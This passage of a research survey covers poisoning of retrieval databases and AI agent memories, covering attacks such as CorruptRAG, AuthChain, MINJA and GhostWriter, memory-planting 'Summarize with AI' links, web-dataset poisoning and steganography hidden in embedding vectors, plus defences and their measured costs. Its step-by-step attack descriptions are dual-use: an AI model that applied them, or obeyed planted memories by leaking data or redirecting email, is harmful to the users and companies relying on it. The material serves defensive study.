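- Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 meant that planted ones made up at most a tenth of what the model read. The attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, and the longer prompts cost more to process.

### Attacks that need only one passage

Five passages on one question take more work to plant than one and are easier to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited the original attack to a single passage, and its success rate fell to between 52% and 83%, depending on the model and dataset (with the retriever unknown). Their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 84% to 98% with a single passage.

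CorruptRAG's passage begins with the question. It then describes the correct answer as an error found in many outdated texts and claims that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. This makes the genuine passages beside it in the prompt look outdated, which may be why retrieving 30 passages instead of 5 hardly reduced the attack's success. The attacker needs to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

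The same study tested whether a language model could detect planted passages. The model caught 95% of those that contained an instruction, such as to output a certain answer, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. It also wrongly flagged 20% of clean cases. CorruptRAG's passages make a false claim but contain no instructions, so a detector built to find instructions misses most of them.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduces AuthChain, which creates a planted passage without using the correct answer. A model first lists the people, things and relations in the question. The passage then covers all of them in one connected account and cites a suitable institution and a recent date. In tests against six models with the full databases, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87% of questions from HotpotQA, 82% from MS-MARCO and 78% from Natural Questions.

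The appeal to authority accounts for much of the attack's success. In a separate experiment, the researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and changed the correct answers in genuine documents to false ones. When three-quarters of the documents in the prompt were still correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time, but this rose to 46.1% when the false documents included an institution's endorsement. Three rounds of relevant dialogue beforehand gave some protection, reducing AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 from between 74% and 90% to between 54% and 61%.

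*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these attacks. The attacker writes a passage that presents the accepted answer as formerly correct, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists up to 15 authorities that supposedly now endorse the false answer. The paper reports success rates of 61% to 91%. However, its database for the Natural Questions dataset held only about 120 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so a search could hardly avoid the planted ones. A test with up to 100,000 genuine passages is more convincing, but it covered only one dataset and one model. The four models in the study had 4 to 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the strongest models of 2026 would resist the attack.

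Success rates from different teams are also hard to compare. Lu and colleagues tested the simpler version of CorruptRAG and measured success rates of 28% to 58%, far below the 84% to 98% in the original study. The two teams used different models and retrievers. Lu and colleagues also used a model to judge whether each answer adopted the false claim, and excluded questions that the system had already answered with that claim before the attack.

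All these attacks assume that the attacker can predict the question at least roughly, which is often easy. Anyone at the company with the €150 hotel limit can guess that colleagues will ask who approves a more expensive room. The exact wording matters little, since AuthChain's success rate changed by only a few points when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

### Who can get a passage into the database

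The experiments also assume that the attacker can write to the database. The researchers put finished passages directly into it, bypassing any editor who might reject them and any chunking software that might separate the copied question from the false answer. How realistic this is depends on where the documents come from.

| Source of documents | Who can add text | What may stop a planted passage | How well the experiments fit |
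|---|---|---|---|
| Public wiki | Almost anyone | Another editor reverts the change before the software copies the page | Well, if the copy comes first |
| Shared company drive | Employees, and outsiders whose files employees save there | Folder permissions, or a colleague who notices | Well for an insider, less well for an outsider |
| Support-ticket archive | Any customer who opens a ticket | Often nothing, if the software indexes every ticket | Well |
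| Closed, reviewed library | Authors whose texts a reviewer accepts | The reviewer | Poorly |

The researchers mostly consider the first kind of source. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and their attack needs only a few edited documents. Volunteers may remove a false edit within minutes, but a company that copied the page while the edit was live keeps the false version until it next updates its index. Zou and colleagues also mention fake news sites and insiders who add texts to a company's private database.

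The table's ratings for the company sources are reasoned judgements, not measurements. A ticket archive deserves particular suspicion because strangers write much of it. A customer could open a ticket that asks a common question and "answers" it in the next sentence, which is the form PoisonedRAG uses. Indexing only staff replies would prevent most such attacks, but would also lose the customers' descriptions of their problems. An outsider can get a file onto a shared drive only if an employee saves it, but employees save invoices, brochures and résumés from outsiders every day.

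Poisoning a library is much harder when people review documents before adding them. A reviewer who knows the subject would probably reject CorruptRAG's blunt note about outdated texts, though ToxicRAG's invented history might get past someone in a hurry. *One Shot Dominance* acknowledges that AuthChain has not been tested on private databases with strict access controls or in fields where experts verify what goes in. Text can still enter without review when authors can edit an approved document and the software re-indexes it automatically, when an AI agent saves notes to itself, or when strangers can reach the database over the internet.

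### Stored, retrieved and believed

A successful attack involves three events. The database stores the passage, a search returns it, and the model gives its answer. The last is sometimes called believing the passage, although it says nothing about what goes on inside the model. The overall chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(believed, if retrieved)

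The experiments set the probability that an attacker can get a passage into the database to 1. AuthChain's passages reached the top five for 94% of Natural Questions targets, and the attack succeeded on 78%, so the models gave the false answer in about 83% of the cases where they received the passage. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting a passage into the database, the overall success rate would fall to about 8%. A company that controls its sources well should discount the published rates in this way.

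A planted passage can rank first in the search results without changing the model's answer. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG with one passage per question put a planted passage first for 90% of questions, but the attack succeeded only 30% to 46% of the time. ToxicRAG put a planted passage first for just 47% of questions, yet succeeded 86% to 91% of the time. These ranks are only a rough guide because they count any planted passage, including ones written for other questions. The search was a bigger obstacle than the model on MS-MARCO, where the database held over 9,000 genuine passages. A planted passage reached the top five for only 66% of questions there, and ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 63%.

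Zou and colleagues automatically counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, even if the reply did not present it as true. In one planted passage, John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this but added that Andrew Lloyd Webber was the composer in our reality, and the reply was still counted as a success. When the researchers read the replies instead, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

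### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one passage can lead it to disregard the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and software combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil only the answer from its own group.

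The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. The table shows the votes for k = 5, with correct answers first, when every planted passage produces the same false answer. For comparison, the last column gives the attack's success on Natural Questions without a vote, from the appendix to *PoisonedRAG*.

| Planted passages in the top 5 | Vote if all genuine passages give the correct answer | Vote if only two genuine passages answer the question | Attack success without a vote |
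|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 | 48% |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 | 76% |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 84% |
| 4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 90% |
| 5 | 0–5 | 0–5 | 100% |

If the system retrieves five passages and every genuine one is useful, an attacker needs three planted passages among the five to win a majority vote. If all five are planted, the model never sees a genuine passage, so no voting rule can help. The original PoisonedRAG attack plants five.

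The third column is often closer to real searches. Zhang and colleagues examined the top five passages for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most questions, fewer than three supported the correct answer. If the other genuine passages abstain, two planted passages can force a tie, or just one if only one genuine passage supports the correct answer.

Voting should work particularly well against CorruptRAG, because the planted passage relies on discrediting the other retrieved passages and can't do that if the model reads it alone. Zhang and colleagues tried four defences, but not RobustRAG, so this remains to be tested.

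### What RobustRAG guarantees

RobustRAG was the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an attacker can plant up to k′ passages in the top k. At worst, these push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages, which leaves k − k′. If n₁ of the remaining passages vote for the leading answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is safe whenever

n₁ − n₂ > k′

because k′ extra votes for the runner-up can't close the gap. With k = 5 and two planted passages, three genuine votes for the correct answer are enough, since 3 − 0 > 2. Two are not. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

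Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Another version combines the predictions for each next token.

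The main tests allowed one planted passage among ten. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer for 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. When the model had to write a short answer, the keyword version guaranteed a correct one for 38% of the news questions and 26% of those in the Natural Questions dataset. If five of the ten passages were planted, the guaranteed share fell to zero.

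The guarantee covers the worst possible attack, and the defence did better against actual attacks. On the short-answer news questions, one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 80% of the time without the defence and 15% with it. Without an attack, ordinary RAG answered 69% of these questions correctly, the keyword version of the defence 71% and the token version 62%. Answers took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long with the defence. On a longer task, writing short biographies, quality scores fell from 78 to between 63 and 71. The researchers left out questions that need facts from several passages. The method is poorly suited to these because no single passage contains the answer.

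### Newer defences and their costs

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also obtains an answer from each passage, but then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives the model only those passages. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. With up to 20 passages, it can try every possible set.

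If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would keep exactly the genuine passages whenever fewer than half were planted. The proof for a fallible checker assumes that at most a fifth are planted, that the checker's error rate stays below a limit, and that k is large. The team's checker was about 91% accurate on ordinary pairs of statements and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Shen and colleagues report that the method is highly accurate when there is no attack and resists attacks better than earlier defences.

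Preferring higher-ranked passages makes sense for web search, where Google and others have spent decades fighting manipulation of their rankings. A company's vector index lacks that protection. It ranks passages by their similarity to the question, which an attacker can increase by copying the question into a planted passage, so breaking ties by rank might favour the planted passages.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves slightly more passages than it needs, forms many subsets of them, turns each subset into a vector, and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors. The model receives the text of the subset at the centre of that region. The size of the subsets matters a great deal. Five passages, for example, make ten possible pairs. One planted passage appears in four of them, which leaves a clean majority, but if two passages are planted, at least one of them appears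 in seven pairs.

Another defence, AstuteRAG, compares the passages with what the model learned in training, over several rounds. In the tests in *One Shot Dominance*, it lowered AuthChain's average success across the six models from 87% to 41% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 29% on MS-MARCO and from 78% to 29% on Natural Questions. With AstuteRAG in place, accuracy was still 18 to 25 percentage points lower under attack than without one. The comparison leaves out the accuracy of ordinary RAG without an attack, so it is unclear how much, if at all, AstuteRAG reduces accuracy in everyday use. It would also help little with the hotel limit, because a model that has never seen the company's policy has nothing to compare the passage with.

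Filtering out suspicious passages can make a RAG system's answers less accurate. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack against TrustRAG, a defense that groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes suspicious groups. The attack mixes false text with harmless text, avoids copying the question, and changes words so that the planted passages' vectors spread out. TrustRAG still reduced the attack's success, but accuracy fell substantially on questions that a model can answer only from the retrieved documents, which are the questions companies build RAG systems to answer.

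On these results, answering from each passage separately is the most promising defence for short factual questions if several independent genuine passages usually cover the subject. If a company has a single travel policy and only one genuine passage states the hotel limit, one planted passage ties the vote. That company would do better to restrict who can write to the collection, or to give the official policy precedence over everything else.

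### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A bad output is easier to trace to its source with RAG than with training, because the system can record which passages it put in the prompt. If it retrieves five passages per query (k = 5), an investigator has five to check instead of millions.

Zou and colleagues considered having people inspect the retrieved passages after each error, but thought it too time-consuming because errors have many causes besides poisoning. Lu and colleagues mention two automated systems, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, that try to trace poisoned answers back to the passages responsible. *RevPRAG* (2024) checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs that the answer came from a poisoned passage. This method can flag the answer before a user reports a problem.

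A company can do a basic version of the tracing itself. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells an employee that a director's approval is needed only above €1,500. An administrator looks up the five passages in the log and has the model answer the question from each one alone. Any passage that produces €1,500 may have been planted. Removing one passage at a time and asking again is less reliable, because if two planted passages agree, the model still gives the wrong answer when either one is removed. A defence such as RobustRAG already produces the separate answers, so the software only needs to save them.

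The system has to write the log when it gives the original answer. If the administrator repeats the search a week later, the attacker may have deleted the passage, or the index may have changed in other ways. The log should also include the passage's text, because someone could edit the passage later.

The passage could be an attack, a typing error or a draft policy that nobody adopted. To find out which, the administrator needs to know which file it came from, who wrote it and when it entered the index. If the author's account looks suspicious, the administrator also needs to check everything else from that account, including passages about questions that nobody has asked yet.

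Deleting the passage may not be enough either. An attacker who planted ten passages on the hotel limit would still fill all five places after the administrator removed the first five. The administrator has to repeat the search after each deletion until only genuine passages come back. The administrator then has to block the route the attacker used to add the passages, or the attacker can plant them again.

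## Memories that an AI agent writes for itself

Some AI agents keep notes from earlier work and search them when given a new task. The store works much like the document databases in RAG, except that the agent adds most of the entries itself, often without anybody looking at them. An attacker can therefore add an entry without uploading a document, by getting the agent to read something that it will then save.

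### How an agent saves and finds a memory

Suppose the company with the €150 hotel limit gives each employee an assistant that reads email and books travel. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes how such an agent typically works. It stays idle until an event triggers it, such as a request from its user, an incoming email or a scheduled task. It deals with the event and then writes a memory of it. Depending on the design, the memory may be the full text, a summary, a few extracted facts or a list of the steps that worked. When the user makes a request weeks later, the software searches for the memories closest to the request and puts the top k into the prompt.

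An agent that writes its own memories can save them without being told to, and most current designs record every interaction. Consumer assistants save more selectively, keeping short facts about a user's preferences, projects and standing instructions, but these can still be very personal. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 people, in which 28% of the memories contained information that EU privacy law classes as sensitive.

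The agent's software has permission to write to the memory store, but the person who causes it to write may not. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts attacks by who writes the entry. In some, the attacker gets into the store and writes it directly. In others, the agent writes it after reading the attacker's message, file or web page, or after an exchange with another agent that already holds the poisoned memory.

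### Planting memories by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user can plant memories in an agent just by using it. The attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory. One of the agents attacked answers questions about hospital records. It saves each question with its own reasoning, and when somebody asks a new question, it retrieves the most similar saved entries as examples to follow.

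The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks normal questions about A and adds a note claiming that A's data are now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then shortens the note step by step until the agent repeats the claim without any note, because it is following its own earlier records. The last records pair an ordinary question with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient. A later search is likely to return these records because their questions resemble those a doctor would ask.

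The researchers also attacked a shopping agent and an agent that answers exam questions. For each swap, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users.

| Task | Model | Attack questions that produced the false reasoning | Later questions on the target that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patient swapped | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, drug swapped | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
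| Shopping, product swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, product swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, answer shifted | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, answer shifted | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the later attack. Performance on other questions hardly changed, except in the exam task, where it fell by 10 percentage points.

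These memories started empty or nearly empty, and none of the harmless questions concerned the patient, drug or product under attack. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient swap with six genuine records already in the memory, two of them about the same patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B. Retrieving ten records per question instead of three raised the rates to 38% and 27%, because more of the planted records reached the prompt.

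Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real hospital system with millions of records, but this goes further than their evidence. They tested only one pair of patients and used two to four attack questions, while the original hospital tests used 15. They also ranked records by the number of single characters that differ, whereas the original tests ranked them by their embeddings.

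The number of records probably matters less than how many are similar to the victim's question. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the patient swap fell from 69% to 31%, perhaps because questions about different patients are short and nearly identical in form. On the drug and shopping tasks, it stayed above 80%. A patient whose records staff look up every day is probably safer from this attack than one nobody has asked about yet.

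### Planting memories by email

The attacker in MINJA has an account, but in GhostWriter, an attack that Torres and colleagues devised, a stranger without one sends the user an email or a calendar invitation. One such email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker.

The team tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, starting each time from the memories of a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98% of the planted claims and acted on about 60%. The least vulnerable design, ExpeL, treats memories as examples of past work instead of established facts. The attack still worked against it 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

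Two of the designs rewrite incoming text before saving it, which sometimes removed the planted claim. This is weak protection, since *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack built to survive in agents that save only selected facts. A separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), found that planted memories pushed ten undefended agents towards the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of tests. Memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users' own messages.

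### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were also trying to plant memories. A website offers a button marked "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising copy.

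Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Every case involved a real company, not a criminal group. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons, whose makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

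These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. It shows a saved memory that names a trusted source, but it invented that source's website for the demonstration. It says the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that its own Copilot no longer did some of the things people had reported earlier. The figure of 50 probably far underestimates how many such prompts exist, because a count based on links in email probably misses most of the buttons on web pages.

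Promotional instructions can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) describes more than 4,500 trials in which models recommended wireless earbuds from 40 documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction to favour a brand. GPT models recommended that brand 23 percentage points more often, but Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often and Claude Opus 46 points less often. The instruction was in a retrieved document, not a memory, and a model may be more likely to follow an instruction in its own notes. Still, a company that uses these buttons can't be sure they help it.

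### How much attackers use it

The security practitioners quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* treat memory poisoning mainly as a risk to prepare for. One of them, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, said that researchers were doing most of it and that attackers did not yet use it broadly. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the other evidence. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers demonstrated MemoryTrap, a now-closed flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that let one poisoned memory spread between sessions and users. The security firm Forcepoint built its own example, in which a travel assistant reads hidden text on a web page, saves it as a fact and later recommends a fake booking company, according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*.

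There is reason to expect this to change. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found hidden instructions to AI systems on thousands of real web pages, most of them built from a small set of templates. The study wasn't about memory, but anyone who already hides instructions in pages could easily add one telling an agent to remember something.

The small number of known incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than usual, because harm may appear long after the memory is written. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher behind a study of 2,614 simulated attacks explains that some looked normal at every step and became apparent only in later interactions. An employee whose assistant recommends a poor hotel is unlikely to suspect that an email from the previous month caused it.

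### Separate memories for separate users

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA in its basic form, because the attacker's questions then affect only the attacker. Dong and colleagues reply that the attacker could hijack someone else's account, but that is much harder than typing questions. Separate memories don't stop GhostWriter or the links Microsoft found, because both write to the victim's own memory.

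When each user has a separate memory, users no longer benefit from one another's work. Hospital staff ask many similar questions, and an agent with a shared memory can solve one and reuse the solution for everybody. A separate memory also holds fewer genuine records to compete with a planted one, and the retest by Sunil and colleagues suggests that even two genuine records can make a large difference.

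A memory for each team would be a reasonable compromise. Chris Latimer, who runs the agent-memory company Vectorize, says in Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* that most products keep individual users' memories separate, but few yet offer team memories or graded levels of access.

### Source labels

A label that records where each memory came from lets the software treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's own instructions. It is most useful against attacks like GhostWriter, where filters that look only at wording do badly. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for malicious instructions, it caught 85% of the planted emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that defences should limit what an agent may store, because a planted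 policy can look exactly like a real one.

Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each possible memory for its type t and its origin o, and the software calculates

V = t × (1 − o)

It rejects the memory if V is 0.6 or more, or if the memory seems too unreliable or useless to keep. An instruction has a t of 1 and an untrusted sender has an o of 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger gets 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and is rejected. But contact details have a t of only 0.1. A false email address from the same stranger, which is the researchers' main example of an attack, gets 0.08 and can enter the memory if the model considers it essential. Weaknesses like this may explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of planted memories with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two models it helped most.

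The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model that checks the first for signs of manipulation. It admitted an average of 15% of planted memories with the three stronger models, but 77% with the small Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a check on every retrieved memory cut the attack's overall success rate to below 12% with the stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

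In the design the researchers report in most detail, the defence usually made answers match the reference answers slightly less well, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every write and search also needs extra calls to a model. The simulated attackers didn't know about the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Labels do not help with Microsoft's links because the prompt arrives as if the user had typed it, so o is 1 and V is zero whatever the instruction. The assistant would need a separate label for prompts that came from a link.

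Scoring memories without a reliable source is risky. Sunil and colleagues tried a defence that gave each memory a trust score based largely on a model's assessment of the content. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 poisoned memories that had all received perfect scores.

### Asking the user first

User approval works best where labels fail. If an assistant asked "Save this company as a trusted source?" after somebody clicked a summary button, many people would refuse, because they had only wanted a summary. Approval could also stop the false email address if the user checks with the colleague. It would not stop MINJA in a shared memory, because the user who approves the write is the attacker. The shopping agent already used a somewhat similar check, storing only purchases that the user judged satisfactory,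 and the attack still succeeded.

An agent that handles fifty emails a day would annoy its user by asking about each one, and people who see the same question often enough stop reading it. Forcepoint suggests asking only about memories with a high risk score, so the method depends on the scoring. Kasabji recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions, such as payments and contracts. This interrupts the user less often and works even if the poisoned memory is already stored, though it wouldn't catch a biased recommendation. Microsoft lets Copilot users view and delete saved memories, but this helps only people who think to check them.

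### Expiry and rollback

Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do harm. It is most useful against the "trusted source" prompts, which are meant to influence conversations far in the future. It does little against an attacker who can choose when to act. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker using MINJA can plant records immediately before the victim asks. In the defence by Sunil and colleagues, trust scores also declined as memories aged, but none of the 54 poisoned memories in their simulation dropped below the threshold, because all had started with the maximum score.

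A short expiry date makes the agent forget things the user wants it to keep, such as a food allergy or a preferred airline. Kasabji advises reviewing unverified memories and giving them expiry dates. For example, the travel assistant could keep what its user told it until the user changes it, and delete unconfirmed claims from outside emails after a month.

Rollback restores the memory to an earlier copy. It can remove any poisoned memory if the copy is old enough, but it doesn't prevent attacks. Restoring a copy is easy, and Torres and colleagues did it before every attack scenario. But an administrator has to find out when the poisoned memory arrived, and the agent loses everything genuine it has learned since. If a false address had been in the store for three months, the user would lose three months of contacts, deadlines and preferences.

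Removing only the bad memory is less disruptive, but somebody has to identify it first. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes a method for tracing harm back to the stored memories that caused it. A source label would also help, because an administrator could delete everything from the same sender. However, some agents merge new memories into older ones or save summaries of several together, so the false address may survive in an entry that names a colleague as its source. The administrator would also have to check any other agents that received the address, and could not recall the emails already sent to it.

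## Hashes and signatures that reveal altered data

Hashes and signatures let an administrator check whether a stored item has changed without keeping a second copy of it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing €150 to €1,500 in the company travel policy gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. However, an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature guards against this with a pair of keys. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. Without the private key, an attacker can't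 produce a valid signature for an altered version.

### Buying part of a dataset

Most large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list. By then, some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale. Whoever buys a domain controls what later developers download from it.

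*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address. The paper looks up every domain in ten datasets and calculates how many images an attacker could control for $1,000. This table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
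|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses.

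The attacker can't change the captions, which stay in the published list. To test whether changing images alone was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The images came from domains that would have cost $1,000 altogether. An image model trained on the altered copy put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of tests. In a second experiment, they got a chosen harmless picture flagged as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

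They also bought some of the expired domains and logged who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, and returned an error message each time. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none. One domain in CC-3M had changed hands and was serving different images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements.

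### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

The same study describes a second attack, frontrunning poisoning, for sources that an attacker can change only briefly. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, and a false edit that gets into a snapshot stays there permanently, even if volunteers quickly revert it on the site.

Wikipedia took its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady speed. From the timing of earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the software would copy an article. To allow for uncertainty about the copying times, they assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for longer than an hour. Using a more detailed calculation, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into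 6.5% of English articles, the figure that Zou and colleagues cited for PoisonedRAG. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Carlini and colleagues made no edits to test this, and the estimate leaves out account bans and limits on how fast one person can edit.

A stored hash stops the expired-domain attack. If the publisher hashes each image while compiling the list, the buyer of a domain can't serve a different image with the same hash, so the download software discards the replacement. Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot doesn't help, because the false edit is in the text before anyone computes the hash, and every developer's copy of the false article matches that hash.

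The defence against timed edits is to make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, the study estimates that

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles would be protected from such edits. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method would catch a subtle falsehood that editors overlook, and an attacker could choose articles that few people watch.

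### Harmless changes break hashes too

Websites resize their pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions. Each change produces a new hash, even if a person would see the same picture. The researchers had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who kept only the images with matching hashes would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, presumably nearly all of it to innocent changes.

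Perceptual hashes tolerate more change to an image, because similar-looking images get similar codes. The COYO-700M image dataset includes them. They offer little security, though, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

After the researchers contacted them, publishers added SHA-256 hashes to six of the ten datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, but users have to switch it on. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes when the team updated its paper. Hashes reveal altered data only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

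### Hiding data inside vectors

Many companies scan outgoing files and messages for confidential material. The scanners can read a payroll spreadsheet but can't interpret a vector of 3,072 numbers. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) examines how this could be exploited by an insider who can write to the software that creates vectors and read the database's backups, but can't take documents out without setting off an alarm. The insider hides the confidential data in the vectors of other documents, and an accomplice decodes it from a backup.

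Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary. To hide one in a vector index, the sender changes a document's vector slightly, and the size and pattern of the changes encode the message. The altered vector still points in nearly the same direction, so searches still find the document. In the working version, an accomplice recovers the message by comparing the altered vector with the original, so the method suits documents that the attackers added themselves.

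Wanger tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and four open embedding models on 68 chunks of invented personnel files, financial reports and similar documents. One of the open models also processed 16,763 chunks of medical text and 10,002 chunks from the question site Quora. Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on clean vectors, then used them to score a mixture of clean and altered ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results below are for the OpenAI model, and the last column shows how often a reworded question still retrieved the right chunk first.

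| Change to the vectors | Cosine similarity to the original | Score of the better detector | Right chunk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | – | 82.8% |
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.50 | 82.8% |
| Scaling (making each vector longer or shorter) | 1.000 | 0.40 | 82.8% |
| Random noise | 0.874 | 1.00 | 80.4% |
| Adding the same offset to every vector | 0.527 | 1.00 | 74.5% |

The detectors caught noise and offsets easily, but they rated scaled vectors as more normal than clean ones. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* incorrectly reports that they caught scaling reliably. Scaling carries very little data, so failing to catch it matters less than failing to catch rotation.

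Rotation turns all the vectors together, so each vector keeps its length and its angle to every other vector, and the collection keeps its shape. The detectors look for vectors that don't fit the usual shape, so a small rotation leaves them almost nothing to detect. Their scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 on every model and collection.

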